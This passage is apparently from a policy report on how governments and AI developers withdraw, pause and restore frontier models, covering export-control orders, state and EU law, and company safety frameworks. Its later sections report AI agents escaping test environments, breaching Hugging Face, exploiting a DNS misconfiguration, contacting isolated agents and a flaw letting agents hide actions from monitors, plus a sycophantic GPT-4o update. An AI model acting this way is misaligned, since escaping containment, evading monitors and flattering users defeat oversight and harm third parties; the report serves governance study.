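BIS has a more public tool. Mayer Brown points to 0Y521, a holding category in the export lists, where the bureau could list the technical characteristics of models that concern it. Every developer would then know what brings a model under control and, by implication, what would release it. Kessler showed little enthusiasm for rulemaking. When Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should look harder at the agency's policies before funding more enforcement, Kessler said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", according to S&P Global.

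### Is using a model the same as exporting it?

The order's validity depends on whether a person who types a question to Fable 5 and reads the answer has received an export. US law recognises two relevant kinds of export. The first is sending an item out of the country. The second is a "deemed export", which occurs when someone in the United States releases technology or source code to a foreign person. The law treats that release as an export to the person's home country.

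Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights probably do receive technology in this sense, but ordinary users do not see the weights, the design or the source code. Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 BIS rule that potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing about the technology. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control so long as no technology or source code was transferred. Those opinions were still on its website when Lutnick wrote his letter. Mayer Brown notes that a bill pending in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought BIS lacked that authority.

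The government's best reply is probably distillation, which means asking a model a vast number of questions and training another model on the answers. If a foreign laboratory can copy a model's abilities this way, access begins to resemble a transfer of the technology. Harvard Law Review answers that the regulations exclude finished programs from deemed exports, even though engineers can, with effort, work backwards from a program to its source code. The analogy is good but doesn't settle the matter, because Anthropic itself has often warned that foreign laboratories do extract capabilities by systematic querying. Distillation is also a different danger from the jailbreak that led to the June order.

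Another possibility, raised by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, is that individual answers might count as controlled technology. The regulations cover information needed to develop certain controlled items, and an answer containing it does reach the user. This theory would suit a case about exploit code better than the theory Lutnick chose. But his letter imposed the licence requirement on the two models by name and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help to build.

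Other laws might not have served him better. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have put model weights on the control list, but it did not cover access to models, and the Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025. Treasury's sanctions law covers some cloud services, but it forbids controls on "informational materials", which might include a chatbot's answers.

If access to a hosted model is an export, BIS can attach conditions to the return of almost any such model that foreigners use. If it isn't, the department had no power to withhold Fable 5 from ordinary users, and little binds Anthropic to the promises it made in June beyond its own consent and its wish to avoid another letter.

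### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Anthropic did not take the question to court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a startup that makes litigation software, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June (The Star, *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*, 2026). It asked the judge to vacate the order and indicated that it would also seek an injunction against enforcement (The Next Web, 2026).

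Legion had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and was building it into products that draft and manage legal cases. It employs developers who work from Canada, so even an order that exempted Americans would have hurt it. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* quotes Legion as insisting that Anthropic "took no independent action" and complied only under threat. This matters because a plaintiff must show that the defendant caused its loss, and Anthropic, not the government, switched the model off.

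Legion argues that no export classification covers access to a model in the cloud, and that the order goes beyond both the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency-powers statute behind Treasury's sanctions (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)). It also invokes the protection for informational materials. These arguments concern whether the government had the power to issue the order, which is the question challengers tend to focus on because judicial review is limited. Legion also says that finding software vulnerabilities is a common ability of frontier models. That is closer to a complaint that the order was unreasonable, which a court may be less willing to consider.

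Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after the filing. No ruling in the case has come to light, and there may never be one on the main question. The government can argue that Legion has its model back and that nothing remains to decide. Legion can answer that the department expressly reserved the option to reimpose the restrictions, and courts are sometimes reluctant to let a defendant end a case by stopping the disputed conduct when it remains free to resume it. Either way, a lawsuit was a poor way to return the model to service here, because negotiation settled Fable 5's status when the case had barely begun.

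### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before the Fable 5 order, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which was meant to let the government examine new models earlier and on friendlier terms. The order, reproduced in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), assigns the work to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, in consultation with several White House officials and the Commerce Department. They had 60 days, until 1 August, to complete two tasks.

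First, they were to develop the classified cyber benchmarks and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model has crossed that threshold. Second, they were to work with the industry to design a voluntary framework that lets a developer ask whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and choose those partners together with officials.

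Trump did not say what the 30 days are for. Just Security notes the omission and cites press reports that officials wanted time to find and deal with vulnerabilities before the public got the model. He also did not say what happens if they find something serious. The order gives the government no power to refuse a release, and he said he did not intend to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

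That disclaimer applies only to the executive order's section on frontier models, and only to requirements for *new* models. Elsewhere in the order, Trump preserved agencies' existing legal authority, including BIS's authority over exports. The Fable 5 order was therefore consistent with the text of the executive order, though not with its spirit. A company that shares its model with the government for the full 30 days gets no promise that officials will leave the model alone afterwards, because the executive order creates no rights enforceable in court.

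### A framework that nobody outside has read

The officials met their deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 3 August that the framework was complete and that the White House would not disclose its contents. The order requires the benchmarks to be secret, but not the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quoted a White House official as saying that "just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them". The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

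The known details of the framework come from people who attended a White House meeting on 4 August. They told Axios that a covered model is a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that neither term is clearly defined (*Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). By September, one participant was summarising the definition as "you know what I mean" (Axios, *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*, 2026). During the 30-day review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log who used it. Various officials would take part, with no single office in charge. Companies left the August meeting without a copy of the framework.

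Nothing in these accounts covers a model already in service. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, calls the framework "a pre-release cooperation mechanism" in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), and the reported contents support his description. The Fable 5 dispute was recent when officials wrote the framework, so it is odd that no attendee described a procedure for withdrawing or restoring a model. The unpublished document may contain more than attendees remembered, but developers had to memorise its rules at a meeting, so they could hardly rely on them during a withdrawal.

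A return to service would need to begin with the report of a flaw, but Axios found no process in the framework for companies to report incidents publicly. It also noted that Congress has not defined what counts as an incident or who should investigate one. The framework does not cover open models, and its text reportedly includes a statement that nothing in it restricts them once released. Officials told the industry on 4 August that they were considering extending it to open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

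A later agreement does cover models in service. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary document. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the signatories promised internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, a team to check those controls and fix problems, and outside audits. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that in December they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to aim to have an independent committee of the board review compliance by 31 January 2027. An auditor might well find that a model should be taken offline, but the published commitments leave the decisions to withdraw and restore it to the company.

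### GPT-5.6

The approach was tried before the framework existed. On 26 June, the same day that Mythos 5 returned to its listed users, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of launching it generally as planned. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the change "bad news" and attributed it to a request from the US government. The company described the arrangement as a short-term step while it worked with officials on a repeatable process. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

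Accounts differ on how far the government controlled the preview. OpenAI wrote that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which could mean only that it sent a list. Semafor described the partners as government-approved, and PYMNTS wrote that the administration had pressured OpenAI into the restriction. Nobody has pointed to an order or a legal provision that required the company to wait. Officials did not publish what they had examined in the twelve days between the preview and the approval, or what would have led them to refuse. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the result was an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for deciding approvals.

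Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, an advocacy group critical of the administration, goes further and calls this de facto licensing. He argues that because the government had shut down a competitor's product two weeks earlier, its request to OpenAI carried an implicit threat. Kessler later gave this argument some support when he reminded companies that BIS had tools to use on those that stayed outside the voluntary process. But OpenAI also had its own reasons to agree, which weakens the argument. It was negotiating the terms of future releases, and developers sometimes give security firms a short preview as a precaution without being asked. Still, OpenAI announced the preview as bad news, which companies don't usually do with voluntary precautions.

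GPT-5.6 had never been in general service, so its broad launch was a first release, not a readmission. Even so, the government handled it much as it handled Anthropic's models. Officials allowed named users first and everyone else later, and published no test for moving from one stage to the next. Waiting was much less disruptive for OpenAI than for Anthropic, because OpenAI's customers had not yet built anything on the new model.

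### State laws

American states have legislated more on frontier models than Congress has, but their laws mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and to issue a report with each new frontier model. They must notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Attorney General can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The act does not let state officials order a model offline, so they do not have to decide when one may return.

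A developer could still be penalised under SB 53 for restoring a model carelessly. The act holds a company to the standard it set in its own published framework, so if the company promised certain tests before restoring a model, skipping them would be a violation.

New York came closer to a rule about release. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This clause would have been vague, but it would have applied to a withdrawn model's return as well as its launch. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed it and made the text similar to California's. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee them.

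Two California bills address verification instead. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models and decertify those that fall short. Certification would give a developer a defence against some lawsuits, so losing it would expose the developer to more liability but would not take the model out of service. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state and follow rules on independence. If either idea spread, a developer with a repaired model could hire someone credible to check it, but neither bill defines what result would be good enough.

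### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026, so it could not have done so during the Fable 5 affair. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model if the documents it has requested are not enough to show whether the provider is complying, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. A systemic risk is one that comes from the most capable models and could affect the whole Union. A panel of independent scientists can prompt a systemic risk investigation with a formal alert. The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing and may demand access to the model, including its source code, through its programming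 interface or by other means.

Under Article 93, the Commission may, where "necessary and appropriate", request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk that the evaluation has shown to be serious and substantiated, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". These requests are enforceable, and a provider that ignores one faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

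The article allows a demand for mitigation only where there is serious and substantiated concern. It sets no such condition for withdrawal, the harsher measure, beyond a general requirement of necessity. A court would probably require withdrawal to be proportionate, since EU institutions must not go further than their purpose requires, but a developer cannot tell from the article how serious a flaw would have to be.

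The act says even less about readmission. The nearest thing to a procedure is the "structured dialogue" that the AI Office may open before it requests a measure. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during these talks, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. A company could therefore avoid a withdrawal by promising a fix. But once a model is off the market, the act does not say who checks the repair or how soon the Commission must respond. Presumably the Commission would end its own measure, and could first use its Article 92 powers to test the repaired model. The act leaves the level of risk the Commission would accept largely to a voluntary code of practice.

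Providers have better procedural protection under the act than Anthropic had in June. The act borrows rules from EU product law that require an authority to give exact grounds for a measure and normally allow the company at least ten working days to be heard. In an emergency, the authority may act before hearing the company, but it must then review the measure promptly. The company can also ask the EU courts to annul a Commission decision. Those courts can examine whether the measure was proportionate, which US export law mostly prevents judges from doing.

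Axios notes that the act also requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators. The Commission should therefore learn of some flaws from the providers themselves.

### ChatGPT in Italy

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, dealt with the withdrawal and return of ChatGPT three years before Fable 5. On 30 March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Its president signed the order alone, under urgency rules. He gave four main reasons: OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, it had no evident legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models, ChatGPT sometimes produced false statements about real people, and nothing stopped children under 13 from using it. The European privacy regulation, the GDPR, allows authorities to impose such a temporary ban, and OpenAI could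 challenge it in an Italian court.

OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy. The limit applied to only one kind of activity, but OpenAI could not easily separate that activity from the rest of the service, so it cut off a whole group of users, as Anthropic would later do.

On 11 April the Garante, unlike Lutnick, published a list of conditions and announced that it would lift the ban if OpenAI met those due by 30 April. The company had to post a notice explaining how it used data for training, and rely on consent or legitimate interest, rather than its contract with users, as the legal basis for this use. It had to give people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, a way to object to the use of their data and to have false information about them corrected or deleted. Returning users had to pass an age gate. OpenAI then had until 15 May to run an information campaign, until 31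 May to submit a plan for proper age verification, and until 30 September to put that plan into operation.

ChatGPT came back on 28 April, two days early. The Garante acknowledged the changes, welcomed the return and continued its investigation. Its approval thus covered only a first set of repairs, and OpenAI resumed service with obligations outstanding and the underlying legal question open. In one condition, the Garante accepted an imperfect fix by allowing OpenAI to delete data where correcting a false statement was technically impossible.

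### DeepSeek in South Korea

The South Korean case was gentler in form. After DeepSeek's chatbot became popular in January 2025, the Personal Information Protection Commission asked the company how it handled users' data. DeepSeek admitted it had paid too little attention to Korean law. On the commission's recommendation, it removed its app from the Korean app stores on 15 February, and the commission announced the removal on 17 February. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open. The commission said downloads would resume once the service complied with the country's privacy act.

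The commission reported on 24 April that DeepSeek had sent personal data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent, and had passed the text of their prompts to Volcano Engine, a Chinese cloud firm. By then DeepSeek had added a Korean-language privacy policy and a way for users to refuse the use of their prompts for training, among other fixes. The commission recommended that the company establish a legal basis for sending data abroad and destroy the prompts already transferred. If DeepSeek accepted within ten days, the recommendation would have the force of an order, and the company would have 60 days to report what it had done.

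The app returned to the stores on 28 April. Because DeepSeek had agreed to the suspension, the decision to return was formally its own, and it came back before the 60 days for proving compliance had ended. The commission had inspected the service during the suspension and published its findings, so users could at least use a written account of the faults to judge the return.

The Italian and Korean regulators had an easier task than the Commerce Department, because anyone can check online whether a company has posted a privacy notice. No similar check would show that a safety classifier is good enough, since some attacks will always get through and somebody has to decide how many are tolerable. This is why the Italian and Korean conditions contain no threshold of residual risk. The Commerce Department published no conditions at all, and the difficulty of setting a threshold does not explain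 that, because several of the conditions it reportedly set, such as telling the government about malicious activity, were as easy to write down as anything on the Garante's list.

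## How do developers decide on their own to release, pause and resume?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published rules for deciding whether a powerful model is safe enough to release. All three keep the decision inside the company, and at OpenAI it belongs to the chief executive. None of the three documents has a section on returning a withdrawn model to service. OpenAI and Anthropic both halted work on safety grounds in 2026, but the work was nearly always training or testing, so those cases are only indirect evidence of how a developer would treat a product that customers already use.

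### At OpenAI, the chief executive accepts the risk

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. In each, a model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and the Critical threshold if it creates a new route to such harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It commits to having adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and also during development for a Critical one.

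An internal committee of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, reads one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards and the risk that remains. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones. Its recommendation goes to the chief executive or a person he designates, who makes the final decision and accepts the remaining risk. He may also decide without the group, so it cannot block a decision by delaying. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review his decision, and the board can reverse it.

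The safety group therefore cannot block a release, and nothing in the framework suggests that it could block a return. It is also not very independent, because the chief executive or his delegate appoints its members for one-year terms and picks its chair. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reports that OpenAI did not name the members when it published this version in April 2025. It also reports that Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor, chaired the board committee and that Altman no longer sat on it, so he was not reviewing his own decisions. But the committee does not have to approve anything in advance. In November 2026 OpenAI described its practice even more loosely, writing that its safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee.

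An advantage of this arrangement is that one identifiable person is responsible for the outcome. OpenAI also promises to record the group's reasoning and let employees ask for a summary, so there should be a record inside the company if the chief executive overrules the group. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for a major release, but not what the group recommended.

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For each safeguard, staff must choose a way to measure how well it works and set an efficacy threshold. The framework doesn't include OpenAI's thresholds, and nobody published one for Fable 5. It only suggests things to measure, such as how quickly the company patches a new jailbreak. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first judge that this would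 not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the competitor. Anthropic made a similar comparison with the market when it argued that Fable 5 should not have gone offline.

OpenAI also interprets its own rules. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became its first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity risk, and outside experts claimed that the company had skipped required safeguards against misalignment, in which a model itself pursues harmful ends. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, which it said this model had not demonstrated. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) revisited the dispute in July, after OpenAI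 models had reportedly run on their own for days.

The framework's wording supports the critics' reading. Its table of thresholds lists misalignment safeguards as a requirement for large-scale internal use of a High cyber model, without any condition about autonomy. The phrase OpenAI relied on is in the neighbouring column, where the framework explains the risk. It is possible but strained to read that explanation as limiting the requirement, and no outsider has the power under the framework to settle the question.

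The staff who assess models may also have lost influence. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among other teams. OpenAI denies disbanding the team. The Safety Advisory Group is a separate body, but it depends on others to test the models and write the reports it reads.

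### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, a week after Fable 5 returned. Under the policy's second version, staff had to argue in a written report that a new model was far enough below the thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The report went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who made the final decision. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy around published safety goals and Risk Reports, in which it quantifies risk across all its deployed models. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as a voluntary framework.

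Semafor reported at the time that the same rewrite dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. In version 3.1, Anthropic then made explicit that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic can therefore still pause but is less obliged to, which makes it harder for an outsider to show that the company should have paused and didn't.

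Anthropic gives outsiders a larger formal role than OpenAI does. Since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors, has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval for the choice of reviewers. At OpenAI, outside testing depends on whether the company thinks a model warrants it and whether a suitable tester is available. A review is more credible when the company did not choose the reviewer alone, and such a review could help in judging a repair. But a Risk Report covers the company's models together, and none of Anthropic's announced changes gives the trust or the reviewers a vote on whether a particular model goes into service.

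Anthropic has also judged its own compliance with rules that it wrote and can change. In October 2024 it reported several lapses from the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, including a round of evaluations that it finished three days late. Few developers would volunteer this information, and the delay probably did no harm. But Anthropic itself judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it then lengthened the required interval between evaluations from three months to six.

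Google DeepMind divides the decision among internal bodies. Under the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model that reaches a "critical capability level" needs a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Google releases the model only after a corporate governance body finds the safety case adequate. On paper, this body can veto a release, which OpenAI's advisory group cannot do, but Google's own executives and staff hold that veto. The framework also provides for updating a safety case after release, so Google could use the same procedure for a repaired model.

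### What the companies' rules say about a flaw found after release

OpenAI promises in its Preparedness Framework to validate any reasonable evidence it finds that its safeguards are not working as expected, and to review whether they are sufficient. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes this as an ongoing commitment. The framework does not specify when OpenAI would withdraw a model during such a review, or what the review would have to find before the model could return to service.

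The ordinary release procedure might apply to a return anyway. It covers any significant change in a model's deployment conditions that makes the earlier reports "no longer reasonably applicable". Adding a new classifier after a jailbreak has shown that the old one was inadequate is arguably such a change. The advisory group would then assess the repaired model as if it were new. Staff in a hurry could argue instead that an extra filter can only make the model safer and that the earlier reports still hold. The advisory group settles doubtful cases about which models the framework covers, so it has some real power on this question.

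OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to comply with frontier AI laws in California and the European Union, although OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework its foundation. The new document outlines an incident response plan. Staff establish whether a report describes a genuine safety incident and how severe it is, find the cause, contain the problem and work on longer-term solutions. They may then hold a retrospective. These steps cover most of the sequence that O'Brien and colleagues proposed in 2023, but the outline does not include a decision to restore service or specify who would make it.

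Two provisions would still be useful after a withdrawal. When OpenAI judges that a model's residual risk is acceptable, it must record why and list foreseeable conditions under which that judgement might no longer hold. If it did this thoroughly, it would know in advance what should trigger a withdrawal and therefore what a repair must fix. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI must also reassess the risk and update its report if a serious incident materially undermines the case for accepting that risk. The framework does not require it to keep the model offline until the reassessment is finished.

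OpenAI uses the governance framework to comply with California's SB 53, so state officials could probably penalise the company for skipping a reassessment that the framework required. Penalising a hasty return to service would be much harder, because OpenAI has made no promise about how it would restore a model.

In October 2024, Anthropic described a more technically detailed plan for responding quickly to jailbreaks. Staff would retrain its classifiers against a new jailbreak, then validate and test them. If they could not patch it immediately, Anthropic would adjust the model's instructions to reinforce its safety limits, and human reviewers would handle difficult cases. The plan assumes that the model keeps running while engineers work on a fix, which may help explain why Anthropic resisted taking Fable 5 offline over what it regarded as a narrow jailbreak.

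### Only one of the stops concerned a public product

The table lists the best-documented cases in which a developer stopped or delayed something on its own. In each case, the same company decided, or will decide, when to resume.

| Case | In public use? | Stated condition for going ahead | Outcome | Outside check of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Yes | None; OpenAI reverted to the previous version | Previous version restored within days | None known |
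| OpenAI's training of models meant for release, August 2026 | No | Better-protected research systems and wider monitoring | Resumed after two weeks | None known |
| OpenAI's largest planned training run, August 2026 | No | More evidence of alignment from smaller runs | Restarted on 28 August | None known |
| OpenAI's training and internal use of its most capable models, September 2026 | No | Confidence in additional safeguards | Resumed on 1 October | Outside reviewers had examined the systems earlier but had not verified the fixes |
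| GPT-6.1 Astra | No | OpenAI's safety standards | Held back | None known |
| Anthropic's next frontier model, November 2026 | No | Higher safety and security standards | Start of training moved to January | None known |

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. After public complaints, OpenAI began to restore the previous version on 28 April. It later admitted that some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off before launch, and that it had released the update anyway because its formal tests and a trial with users looked good.

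This is the only case in the table in which customers lost a model they were using. Even here, OpenAI went back to a version that millions of people had already used, so it did not have to make the much harder decision of whether a modified version was good enough.

The other cases concern work inside the company. Stopping it still costs money and causes delays, but no business suddenly fails as a result, so the pressure to resume comes from the company's own schedule and its competitors. A developer that restarts training has to worry mainly about what the model itself might do or about someone stealing it, while one that restores a public model also has to worry about what millions of users will ask for.

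### The summer pauses at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI identified GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model as the cause. The company had made both models less likely to refuse cyberattacks in order to measure what they could do. It promised to take its review of the incident to the advisory group and the board committee. OpenAI later admitted that nothing had been monitoring the model that escaped, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

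Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI then stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any work that could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI later restored a more limited and secure way of executing code, and assessed each workload before letting it resume. The return was partial and staged, like those described for public models. Nothing in the reports suggests that OpenAI withdrew the public version of GPT-5.6, whose ordinary refusals were still in place. In the same month, OpenAI disclosed that it had added monitoring and then restored an internal model built for long tasks.

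On 6 August OpenAI concluded from tests of Astra, a model it was preparing for release, that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, gives this finding and the Hugging Face incident as reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from scores on the results. During the pause, OpenAI attacked its own research systems to find weaknesses and extended its monitoring.

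OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold for longer. It wanted to use smaller runs first to study how the models behaved, validate the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment (that the models act as their developers intend). This order was sensible because a small run can reveal a problem before it becomes expensive or dangerous. OpenAI did not say how much evidence would be enough. It later wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it restarted the run on 28 August, ten days after announcing the hold.

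Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that a significant number of workloads related to Astra and cybersecurity were still paused at that point and could not resume until they met a tougher security standard. This is a better rule than a fixed waiting period, because a team that has not upgraded its systems cannot resume just by waiting. Help Net Security describes parts of the standard, including stronger isolation for untrusted code, tighter network restrictions and fewer standing access privileges for staff, but an outsider could not tell from that description whether a particular workload passed.

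OpenAI explained more precisely when it would pause a model's activity than when it would resume it. Under its new monitoring system, small classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token, the unit of text it generates, and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. Safety, security and research staff must then pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The requirement covers all reinforcement-learning training and all evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

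The rule favours caution because unsure staff have to stop. It gives the safety teams more power over training than over releases, because they can help to halt a run on their own authority, while the advisory group can only make recommendations to the chief executive. There is no published rule for how long an activity stays paused after a true alert, or for who clears it to resume.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring added 20% to the computing power needed for the activity it covered, and the higher security standards significantly delayed its research. A company that only wanted to look careful could have chosen less burdensome measures. But the burden does not show that the measures were sufficient, and OpenAI's next incident exposed a weakness within about a month of the pause.

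### The September pause and the restart on 1 October

In September, OpenAI's monitoring caught a failure in its isolation of a model during training. The model exploited a mistake in the configuration of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and reached the live internet. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

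OpenAI had also replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face attack through the new monitors. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment and more than 30 hours before the breach at Hugging Face. The replay is useful evidence that the repair addressed the original failure, but OpenAI ran it on an incident it already understood. The September alert is stronger evidence because nobody had planned the escape. The escape also shows that the August work had not closed every route to the internet, so OpenAI had resumed training in an environment a model could still leave.

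OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models and their use with tools, and said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. This condition depended on the company's own confidence, and another developer could be less confident given the same evidence. Nobody could have used the statement to tell OpenAI that it was restarting too early.

The pause lasted 11 days. *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, from Asianet Newsable, quotes OpenAI as saying that it tested the repairs by having teams of AI agents try to break out of the research systems. At first they succeeded. They used previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services to escape their enclosures, move between systems and reach the internet. They also found ways to communicate with agents they were meant to be isolated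 from. OpenAI fixed these faults, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training and internal use on 1 October. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the September escape to the 2nd, but the 11-day count and earlier press reports point to the 20th.

OpenAI came close to stating a standard in this account. It wrote that the agents had found no easy way to get online "while concealing their activity from our monitors". Under that test, an escape route would be acceptable if it was difficult to use or if the monitors could detect it. This is arguably reasonable, because perfect isolation may be impossible and a visible escape gives staff time to intervene, as they did in September. But the test depends heavily on the monitors. It also appeared in an explanation published three weeks after the restart, so it is unclear whether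 OpenAI had chosen it beforehand or was describing what it happened to find.

OpenAI resumed training on stricter terms. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and teams of its strongest models continue to attack the system. These measures reduce the danger from any flaw the tests missed, and they make the restart easier to defend than if the company had only patched the known faults.

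The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two safety evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in 2026. One would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, a weakness that would undermine the standard OpenAI described. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. The evaluators had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed.

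OpenAI went ahead without waiting for an outside body to verify its fixes, although verification is where such a body could have contributed most. This does not mean the fixes failed. METR and Redwood were conducting a pilot rather than certifying a restart, and OpenAI let them look at systems that most companies would keep private.

By then OpenAI was moving towards a more formal procedure. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration for now. Even ordinary documentation would be an improvement, because a reviewer could compare what the company expected before a restart with what happened afterwards. The press accounts of the 1 October restart mention no such document.

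### Anthropic stops testing and postpones training

After the Hugging Face disclosure, Anthropic found evidence that its models had also breached real-world systems during evaluations, Axios reported. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, according to its 31 August post. Like OpenAI's summer pauses, this stopped research but did not take a product away from customers.

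Anthropic's later delay was unusual because no incident caused it. On 30 November, in a post that also called for legislation, Amodei announced that the company would begin training its next frontier model in January instead of November. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports Amodei's explanation that the company had raised the safety and security standards it must meet before training begins. It had already moved dozens of employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It had also set up highly restricted computing clusters to make its model weights harder to steal, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

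Amodei argued that a six-week delay is substantial when only a few months separate the leading American developers. A company that voluntarily postpones its next model gives up part of its lead, which is better evidence of restraint than publishing another principle.

The announcement is less useful as a guide to when training may begin. The number of security issues shows how much work Anthropic has done, but not how many serious weaknesses remain or how many it would accept. If the work is unfinished in January, Anthropic can extend the delay or decide that it has done enough. A condition that outsiders could check would be more useful than the date. For example, Anthropic might wait until a reviewer approved by its trust had tested the new clusters.

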